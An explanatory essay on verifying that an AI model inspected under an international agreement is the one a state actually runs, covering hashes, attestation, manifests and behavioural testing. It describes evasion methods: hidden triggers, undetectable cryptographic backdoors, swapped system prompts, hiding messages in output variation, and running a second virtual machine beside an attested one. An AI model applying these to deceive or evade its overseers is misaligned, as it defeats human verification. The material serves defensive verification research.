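# Verifying that an inspected AI model is the one deployed and in control

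## What must be shown before an inspection of an AI model means anything?

AI verification is the work of checking, from outside, whether what a company or government says about its AI systems is true. It draws on arms control, where inspectors have long counted other countries' missiles, and on computer security, where parties who distrust each other still need to agree on facts. One branch concerns the goals of AI models. If a powerful state plans to let a model advise it or act for it, its rivals will want to know whether that model is disposed to keep agreements and avoid war. A rival that could examine the model and find its goals acceptable would have a kind of evidence it can never get about a foreign leader, whose mind can't be inspected. But the inspectors would be examining a file, and what they learn about it doesn't by itself show how the state will behave.

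Suppose state A tells a rival state, B, that its model, M, will make its important decisions on defence and trade. A lets B's inspectors examine M for as long as they like, and they come away satisfied with its goals. What follows assumes that B is right about M, though whether anyone can read a model's goals that reliably is a hard question of its own. A is the *prover*, the party that makes a claim about its AI, and B is the *verifier*, the party that checks it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND.

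### Files, hashes and computing power

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its *weights*. During training, a program feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output. The weights, together with the program that runs them, determine how the model behaves. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one disk. *Inference* is running the finished model on an input to produce an output. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually with far less computing than the original training. It changes the weights, so the result is a different file.

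*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run a model. People count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that rate, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Inference needs far less compute per answer than training does in total, but a model that serves millions of users can occupy as many chips as its training did.

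B will want to recognise M's file later, but A is unlikely to let B keep a copy. B can instead keep a *hash*, a short digest that a standard formula computes from the file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written out as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and the formula's design makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same digest. If A gives B the hash of M's file on the day of the inspection, A has made a *commitment*, meaning that it cannot later pass off another file as the one B saw. But the commitment does not oblige A to run that file, and B cannot tell from the hash what A's data centres are doing.

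### Five claims

For the inspection to tell B how A will act, five further things have to be true.

1. The file that B inspected is the file that A runs. Suppose A keeps M in the inspection room and loads its data centres with a sister model, which shared M's training until the last month and then went through a different final stage. The two answer ordinary questions alike. B now knows a great deal about a file that nobody uses.

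2. The program and instructions around the file are as A declared them. Weights do nothing until software feeds them an input, and the same software can add standing instructions, connect tools or filter the output. Say A's software places a false briefing ahead of every question, to the effect that B has already mobilised. M's weights match the hash and its goals are the peaceable ones B found, and it recommends a strike in self-defence.

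3. Later changes have not altered M's goals. Six months on, A fine-tunes M on military logistics to make it better at planning supply routes. The new training also leaves M readier to treat B's losses as costless, which nobody in A's government wanted or noticed. B's report describes a model that has ceased to exist.

4. No undeclared system rivals M. A runs M as promised, and in a facility that B has never heard of it runs a second, stronger model whose goals no outsider has seen. When a crisis comes, the second model plans A's cyberattacks while M goes on giving mild and truthful answers.

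5. M's outputs settle A's important decisions. M drafts a reply to B's ultimatum, three ministers read it politely, and the government does what they had agreed over dinner the night before. The other four claims all hold, and B has learned nothing about A's conduct.

Engineers have begun work on the first two. Amodo, a hardware firm with a stake in the field, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology should make it possible to prove, among other things, that the model running on given chips is a specific one that passed certain tests. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the site of a Tsinghua University research centre, that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. One way to produce such evidence is remote attestation,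 in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded.

The fourth claim is of a kind that is harder to prove because it is negative. A single hidden data centre would refute it, but inspectors could not prove it however many empty warehouses they searched. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, counts this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the field's main challenges. The fifth claim is hard because it concerns ministers and generals at least as much as machines.

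B needs to establish all five claims. If it were 90 percent sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be 59 percent sure that all five were true. Even that figure assumes that any failures are accidental. A government that means to cheat will look for the claim that B checks worst and cheat there, so extra effort on the others helps B very little. Baker and colleagues make the same point about verification in general, that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the weakest point. They add that a patient cheat might also combine several violations, each too small to notice.

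### A cheat who does not want to be caught

B is unlikely to get certainty on any of this, but it may not need it. Cryptographers who design protocols for mutually distrustful parties have usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a *malicious* one may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a type between them. Their *covert adversary* may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. Protocols built for such an opponent leave cheating possible but guarantee that the honest parties will detect it with good probability. This weaker guarantee allows highly efficient protocols.

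A government that has signed a treaty and values its standing looks a good deal like this. Let *p* be the chance that B detects a violation, *C* the cost to A of exposure, and *G* what A gains by cheating. Then cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

or, put another way, when *p* is larger than *G*/*C*. If exposure would cost A ten times what it stands to gain, anything better than a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough. Repeated checks help too. A monthly inspection with a 10 percent chance of catching a continuing violation has a 72 percent chance of catching it within a year, provided the inspections are independent. Often they will not be, since a hiding place that defeated the first inspection for a good reason will probably defeat the twelfth.

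By the same arithmetic, deterrence looks weak for the fourth claim. If a secret system would let A dominate B within a year, *G* is enormous, and *C* may be small because B could not impose a large penalty after it had lost. Once *G* exceeds *C*, even certain detection fails to deter A. B then has to find the system while it can still respond, so early detection matters more than certain detection. Deterrence also doesn't help with the honest failure in the third claim, because no penalty can discourage a change in M that A hasn't noticed.

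*C* also depends on how B responds to a doubtful result, and most results will be doubtful. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses: asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of the computers in question, and imposing partial penalties. They note that B could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, A could keep *p* low just by refusing to cooperate.

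### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues built a framework for what B would check, starting from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks compute because large numbers of AI chips are bulky and specialised, whereas electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. A would confidentially declare which large clusters of chips it owns and what it uses them for. B would then worry that something in the declaration is false or against the rules, or that something is missing from it. Each of these two worries splits in two.

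| Subgoal | What B checks | Where it bears on the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | A really did the training and inference that it declared | The running file, the program around it, later training |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | The inspection of M itself, which is taken here to have succeeded |
| 2.A | A's declared clusters do no large-scale work that A has left out | No undeclared system |
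| 2.B | A has no undeclared clusters, nor scattered chips that add up to one | No undeclared system |

If all four hold, it follows logically that A has not used large-scale compute against the rules. The paper then describes six layers of verification, each of them a set of methods that could, when fully built, cover all four subgoals alone:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
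- analog sensors, which measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews of personnel
- national intelligence activities

The last three could start with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many accomplices A needs and how loyal they are. According to the paper, it will probably remain possible to circumvent the first three until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

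The word "large-scale" matters to B because it means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and part of B's problem with M involves far less compute. The threshold keeps inspectors out of ordinary computing and suits an agreement about training new frontier models. But fine-tuning that shifts M's goals may need only a small fraction of that compute, and the dozen decisions a year that B fears most would need almost none, since each is a short run of inference. Baker and colleagues say that only the on-chip features and the network taps might track small-scale use of a frontier model. Such use would fall within the analog sensors' margins of error, and too few people would take part for whistleblowers or interviews to be dependable.

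The framework is less useful for verifying who makes the decisions. It covers rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, where "data" includes the prompts a model receives and the outputs it returns. B could therefore hope for a trustworthy record that M received a certain briefing on a certain day and recommended restraint. Whether A's army then stayed in its barracks is not a property of any model, data or code. The paper says that the framework does not necessarily cover matters such as the ownership structures of AI companies, though some of its methods could help there, and a chain of command is a similar matter. M could pass all four subgoals and still be a decoy that the ministers ignore. The personnel layers are best suited to detecting this, because an official could tell an interviewer about it, and it would not show up in power measurements.

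### Where the diplomacy stands

No two governments have agreed to anything like this, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement is thin so far, and the White House fact sheet leaves open what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in Washington's text and the "AI Dialogue" in Beijing's (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

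Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, immediately wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Foreign inspectors, or foreign devices attached to American chips, would be hard to reconcile with that position. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described more modest plans, in which the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

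Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is also in tension with the fifth claim. If a person makes the final decision on every major operation, M's outputs are only advice, and inspecting M reveals nothing about the goals of the person who accepts or rejects it. There are good reasons to want a human involved, but a state that offers its rival this safeguard cannot also offer M's inspected goals as a guarantee of what the state will do.

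Researchers have made more progress on verification than diplomats have. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each can check. The paper sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and acknowledges that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Some of that testing is under way. Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, which checks a model's claimed outputs by recomputing them. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including the failures.

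*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported large disagreements over AI chips and export controls despite a cordial meeting. Washington had tightened its restrictions that same week. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own. If that continues, each side will have to verify models that run on hardware the other designed. AsiaOne expects import duties and the tariff truce to be the unresolved issues when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

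## When do two AI systems count as the same model?

If A promises to keep running "the same model" that B inspected, the two governments need to agree on what "the same" means. Under *bitwise identity*, two models are the same if their files match bit for bit, which B can check by comparing hashes. Under *functional identity*, they are the same if they behave alike on the inputs that matter, within an agreed tolerance. Functional identity seems closer to what B wants, because B cares about behaviour, but it is much harder to check, and a treaty that relied on it alone would make it easy for A to cheat.

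### Different files, same behaviour

A can change M's file without changing what M computes. It might save the weights in another format, or split one huge file into fifty smaller ones to load faster. Either change keeps the values of the weights the same, but the hash no longer matches.

Reordering has the same effect. Each layer of a neural network consists of units that add up weighted inputs and pass the result on. If A swaps two units in one layer and makes the matching swap in the next, the network does the same sums in a different order, and the answers agree except for tiny rounding differences. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and practically every arrangement has a different hash.

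In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that any neural network can be converted into another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same output on every input but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. Fine-tuning both networks this way would therefore change only the original. So two models that give identical outputs today may still respond differently to further training.

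Compression is a less clear case. Operators often store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and going from 16 bits to 4 would cut M's file to a quarter of its size. That rounds every weight, so the new file defines a slightly different function. The answers often barely change, but compression can change how a model behaves.

A has honest reasons to do any of these things, such as moving M to new chips or cutting the electricity bill. All of these actions would violate a treaty that recognised only the original hash.

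### Same file, different behaviour

The opposite problem, in which A leaves the weights alone but changes how M acts, is more serious for B. A can do this by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the normal review (Reuters, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025). Newsday reported that the company took nearly two days to give an explanation.

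According to xAI, the change was to Grok's prompt, so a hash of the model's weights would still have matched. The episode also suggests that B can't rely only on the good faith of A's leaders, since one person with the right access could change M's instructions without telling them.

The software that runs the weights can do similar damage by accident. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. The company traced this to three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the output of several models, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates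 a program into instructions for a particular chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. Faults can also affect how a model's words are chosen. At each step, a language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and a sampling rule then picks one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking inference, note that a bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks.

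Anthropic had faced similar complaints in April 2024. In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton replied that the model file "never changes" and that every server ran exactly the same software. That was a good answer to anyone who suspected a swap, but it would have been little help in 2025, when the faults were in the systems that ran the file. By then the company was serving Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own optimisations.

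A third kind of problem appeared in spring 2026, in the Claude Code programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, none of them in the weights or the inference layer. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It had introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. It had also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies shorter. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of tests after the complaints. B's inspectors could more easily miss a change like this, because they would know A's system far less well than Anthropic's engineers know their own.

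Vendors' versions of Kimi K2 provide perhaps the closest thing to an experiment on this question. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download them and sell access to the model. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' *tool calls* (requests the model makes to run another program, such as a search) were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version. The comparison used coarse statistics, so these figures don't measure how many answers were wrong. Some vendors may also have compressed the weights, in which case they were not all running the same file.

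vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* offers a cleaner comparison. A developer ran Moonshot's official weights on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. On about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the same weights on vLLM made 218. This was mainly because vLLM dropped a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model carried on the conversation in plain text. Fixing this and a second formatting error raised the number to about a thousand. Much of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that nobody had offered the model. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a filter that vLLM lacked, so some of the model's apparent reliability came from the software around it.

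One name can even cover more than one set of weights. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, those safeguards passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. They were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If A did the same with M and passed on only the questions about B, M would answer 95 percent of A's questions, but B would have inspected the wrong model for the questions about itself.

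### What random testing can show

Since the same file can behave so differently, B will also want to test behaviour. It could draw *n* questions at random from the kind M will face, put each to both the inspected copy and A's deployed system, and compare the answers. A model's wording is partly random, so B would have to fix the random numbers in advance or compare only the substance of the answers, such as whether M recommends a strike.

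Say the two systems really differ on a fraction *d* of such questions. One random question misses the difference with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. If B sees no difference at all, how large could *d* still be? The usual approach is to find the *d* at which so clean a result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *d*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *d*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *d*, ln(1 − *d*) is close to −*d*, so

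*d* ≈ 3/*n*.

If B finds no differences in *n* tests, B can say with 95 percent confidence that the two systems differ on at most about 3/*n* of such questions. If the true fraction were larger, B would have seen at least one difference more than 95 percent of the time. With *n* = 3,000, the limit is 0.1 percent. If M handles 200,000 questions a day, up to 200 answers a day could still differ. To lower that limit to 20, B would need 30,000 tests with no differences.

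The bound applies only to questions like those in the sample. If one question in 100,000 concerns a military crisis, 3,000 random questions will most likely include none, and A's system could still differ from M on every crisis question. B can test crisis questions separately, and 3,000 of those would give the same 0.1 percent limit for crises, but B can only do this for situations it has thought of.

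A deliberate trigger defeats the method. Suppose A alters M so that it recommends war whenever the input contains a certain string of twelve random letters and digits. Even if B put a random twelve-character string into each of its 3,000 questions, the chance that any of them matched A's string would be about one in 10^18. The bound would still be true, since the two systems differ on far less than 0.1 percent of random questions, but it would be useless to B because A decides when to type the string.

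### Backdoors that no test will find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, against some *backdoors*, B could do no better with skilled testers than with random questions. Backdoors are hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key control a model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm can build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. It could then charge applicants for making that change.

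Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a routine to the original classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine outputs whatever the trainer wants. Otherwise it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

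Having the weights does not help the tester find such an input, but it might reveal the checking routine, which this construction does not disguise.

The second construction also hides the mechanism, but only in much simpler networks. These have a single hidden layer, whose weights the training program draws at random and never changes. The dishonest trainer draws them from an altered distribution that conceals a secret direction, and adding that direction to any input flips its classification. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient method can distinguish the result from an honest network unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A variant for another type of one-layer network relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem. Since the trainer tampers only with the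 random numbers, a proof that it ran the right program on the right data would not rule out the backdoor unless the proof also covered those numbers.

The second result doesn't apply to M, because M has many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept. The signature construction is harder for B to dismiss. They state it for classifiers, but a language model's choice of the next token is a kind of classification, so there is no obvious reason the construction wouldn't apply to M.

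*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines backdoors that an attacker installs by *poisoning*, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data. It shows that if the rule defining a trigger enters training only through the labels on those examples, a defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule. The attacker's training procedure is itself a way of learning the rule, so the defender can run it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this result. It could help B if a third party had poisoned A's data. It helps much less against A, because B would need a supply of working triggers, which A will not hand over, and because A built M and so can write a backdoor straight into the weights.

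Under a treaty, B therefore can't give up the hash check. If A replaced M with a backdoored copy after the inspection, B could test the copy for years without finding an answer that differed from M's, but the copy's hash would fail to match at the first comparison. If the backdoor was already in M when B inspected it, the hash will keep matching even though B's conclusions about M were wrong.

### A definition for a treaty

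A and B could instead define M as a whole configuration, set out in a *manifest* that lists every part of the system that can affect how it behaves. Karvonen and colleagues use a shorter list to check commercial providers. It fixes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, and the verifier sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ from one another. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that to reproduce a model's internal numbers exactly, a verifier must know, among other things, the type of chip, the software versions, how several chips share the work and how many requests are processed together. The format and precision of the numbers made the largest difference.

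Those lists are for checking a single calculation, and they treat the prompt as just another input. B also needs to know what prompt M is always given, what M can access and what information it retains.

| Item | What A declares | Tolerance | How B checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the inspected file and of each approved conversion | None | Hash |
| Inference code | Hashes of the serving program, prompt template, filters and any rule that passes questions to another model | None, except for bug fixes that B has reviewed | Hash, once B has read the code |
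| Numerical precision and sampling | Number format, chip type, temperature and similar settings | The spread found among honest runs | Recorded settings, with judgement about the spread |
| System prompt | Hash of the fixed text and a list of the blanks that A may fill in | None for the text, agreed limits for the blanks | Hash for the text, judgement for the blanks |
| Tools | A list of tools and hashes of their code | No unlisted tools, though live data may vary | Hash for the code, judgement for what the tools return |
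| Memory | Hash of the starting contents and a log of every addition | An agreed size and range of subjects, or regular resets | Hash for the log, judgement for its effect on M |

The first row covers harmless changes to the file. When A wants M in another format, it gives B the conversion program, which B runs on the inspected copy before hashing the result. B has nothing more to do if the conversion is reversible, but if it loses information, as compression does, B should repeat the most important parts of its inspection.

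A matching hash shows that the code has not changed, but not that it works. The compiler fault at Anthropic lay dormant before it did any harm, and a manifest that named the compiler would still have matched while the answers went wrong. B therefore also needs to test behaviour regularly, mostly to catch A's honest mistakes. Moonshot AI already publishes something similar for vendors. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests of a faithful deployment, which the company put together after tracing many bad results to wrong sampling settings. They check the settings first, then image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is a small burden by the standards of arms control.

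Moonshot's tests measure competence, however, and B would have to choose its own measures. A treaty that allowed a 5 percent change on any test would have permitted the line that made Claude Code slightly worse at programming, which would not have harmed B. But a 3 percent rise in how often M recommends striking first would matter to B. The tolerance therefore has to depend on the behaviour, and A and B would have to negotiate each one. Every tolerance also leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya points out that a covert adversary can use unexplained variation in a model's outputs to smuggle out messages or hide extra computation, so B should insist on exact matches wherever it can get them with little effort.

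The hardest items are those whose contents change every day. If M's system prompt has a blank for the current military situation, A could fill it with a false briefing that B has mobilised, and every hash would still match. B would recognise the lie at once if it could read the briefing, but A has legitimate reasons to keep its intelligence briefings from a rival. A might agree to release them after a year, but that would be too late to prevent a war.

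Memory raises a similar difficulty, but more slowly. When Anthropic let Fable 5 keep notes in files while it played a card game, the notes improved its play three times as much as they had improved Opus 4.8's. The effect of a memory depends heavily on the model that reads it, and an inspection of M with an empty memory may be a poor guide to how M behaves after a year of taking notes on B. If each entry in the log includes a hash of the previous one, A can't rewrite old notes without detection. B would still need to periodically load the current notes into its inspected copy and rerun the important tests.

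## Can hardware report which weights are running?

The manifest lists the hashes that B should expect, but B still has to find out what A's machines have loaded. If B asks A's engineers, they can give the right hashes whatever they are running. With *remote attestation*, B relies instead on a report signed by a chip inside the machine. The chip usually reports on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Cloud companies offer TEEs to customers who want to process private data on rented computers without the company seeing it. B would use the same technology to learn what A is running.

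### From a key in the chip to a signed report

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) describes the parts of such a system, which work together in four steps.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. According to NVIDIA, its GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) never expose this key to any software.

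2. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, from the lowest-level firmware up to the operating system. A protected register takes in the hashes one at a time:

   new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every program and on the order in which they ran. A later program can't erase the trace of an earlier one.

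3. B sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before. The chip has to include the nonce in its report, so A can't hand over an old report from before it changed the software.

4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and its firmware version. B checks the signature, checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with one that it has calculated from software it has read.

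An AI server needs more than one such report because a GPU has its own memory and key, separate from the main processor's. M's two terabytes would also have to be spread over many GPUs, and the data passing between them needs protection.

The measurement has to include everything that can change M's behaviour. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurement creates weaknesses. An operator could change what the machine does without altering any measured program, by using a start-up option or feature switch that was left out of the measurement.

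### Weights that load after start-up

M's weights are the most important thing for B to check, but an ordinary start-up report doesn't cover them because the machine reads them from disk after the start-up measurement is complete. Two servers could send B identical reports even if one then loads M and the other loads its sister model. A fresh nonce wouldn't help, since the new report would contain the same start-up measurement.

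Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models running in TEEs, describes its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Its tool, Modelwrap, cuts the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups and repeats this until one 32-byte hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any block changes the root. With 140 gigabytes of weights and groups of 128, about 34 million block hashes shrink to 267,000, then about 2,100, then 17, then one. Unlike a single hash of the whole file, this *hash tree* lets a computer check one block against the root by recalculating only the few hashes above it.

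Tinfoil puts the root in the kernel command line, a short list of settings passed to the operating system at start-up, which the chip measures. The measured software also includes dm-verity, a part of Linux that checks disk reads. Whenever the inference program reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the block. The start-up report thus commits the machine to weights it hasn't loaded yet. Android phones have checked their system files in the same way since 2013.

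A signature on the weights file would be simpler, but it only shows that the file was unaltered when someone checked it. Tinfoil wants to guard against an operator who alters the disk after that check, as A might.

The overhead is small by Tinfoil's own measurements. The hash tree adds about 0.8 percent to storage, because it holds 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of weights. The first load from a fast disk takes about 80 percent longer. Preparing Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and this needs repeating only when the weights change. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed because dm-verity has nothing left to check. From then on, B depends on the TEE to stop anyone from altering the weights in memory. Tinfoil has an interest in these results, but it has published the code, so B could test them.

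Anyone can calculate the root for a public model and compare it with the one in Tinfoil's report. M is secret, so B would calculate the root in the inspection room, from the copy it is inspecting, and take away only the 32-byte root. Every later report from A's data centres should contain the same root. Tinfoil also commits to a configuration file in this way. If A kept M's fixed system prompt in that file, an employee who rewrote the prompt, as someone did with Grok's, would either change the report or stop the machine from starting.

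### What AI companies have tried

Anthropic's interest in TEEs has more to do with preventing theft than with verifying treaties. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a way to run a model on someone else's computers without letting their owner see the weights or the users' questions. The weights stay encrypted on disk. When a TEE starts, it sends a signed report to a key service. The service checks the report and returns the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can read, so a server with the wrong software never gets usable weights.

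This would stop a thief, but it wouldn't stop A, which has the original weights and would presumably run the key service. The design's treatment of software would help B more. The program in the TEE contains no secrets, so every party can read its source code. But whoever compiles it could secretly alter it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a *reproducible build*, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets exactly the same file. B could then work out for itself which measurement a machine running that program should report. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual and that AI software's complexity and secrecy make them harder to achieve.

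TEEs could also host the inspection. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the nonprofit OpenMined tested a joint evaluation designed to keep each side's material hidden from the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Both sides read and approved the test program, which then ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Because the model and data were already public, the trial provides little evidence about security.

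Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, with a model that it did want to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash-Lite model on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, ran the tests. They could not see the weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers. The tests ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on a TEE to keep the questions and answers secret from Google. B would be in the same position if it tested M in one of A's data centres. If A learned the questions, it could train M to pass.

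Such an inspection could also be linked to what A runs later. Tinfoil (2026) has worked with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on audits in which the evaluator can see some of a model's internal activity while the weights stay inside the TEE. If the inspection room and the data centre both produced reports with the same root, A could no longer show B one model and deploy another, as long as both TEEs were sound.

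### A receipt for each answer

A start-up report describes a machine, but B may want evidence about a particular answer, such as the one M gave on the night of a crisis. Several people have proposed signed receipts for this purpose in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and none of these has yet become a standard.

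*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) comes closest to meeting B's needs. After each answer, the program in the TEE signs a short receipt containing the time and hashes of the model, the question, the answer, and the machine's attestation report. A could give B the receipt that day and keep the text secret. If A released the text a year later, B could hash it and compare the result with the receipt to confirm that A hadn't rewritten M's advice.

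Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the model's hash in a receipt doesn't prove that the machine loaded that model. The other two hashes fix the wording of a question and an answer, but don't prove that the model produced the answer. A faulty or malicious program could attach M's hash to a paragraph that a minister had typed. B would have to rule this out by reading the program and using something like Modelwrap to tie it to the weights. This version of the draft also doesn't cover GPUs, which would do nearly all of M's computation.

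B also cannot use the receipts to count M's answers. Each receipt has a sequence number, but a compromised program can write any number, and the count starts again whenever the program restarts. A could therefore ask M the same question ten times and show B only the receipt for the mildest reply.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a longer chain of signatures, from the training data through the weights to each answer. One link records how far each layer of a compressed model departs from the original. B could use that record to set a numerical tolerance for compressed copies of M. The draft expired on 2 October 2026. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an August draft, has a simpler format. The verifier can use the key inside a receipt only to check that nobody has altered the receipt. To know who issued it, the verifier has to get the issuer's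 public key some other way.

### Other machines

Even a perfect report covers only the machine that sent it, and sometimes only part of that machine. Gloria Z points out that an operator can run two *virtual machines*, software imitations of separate computers, on the same hardware. One can run the approved model and attest to it while the other runs something else. Neither can report on what the other is running, because a TEE isolates each of them.

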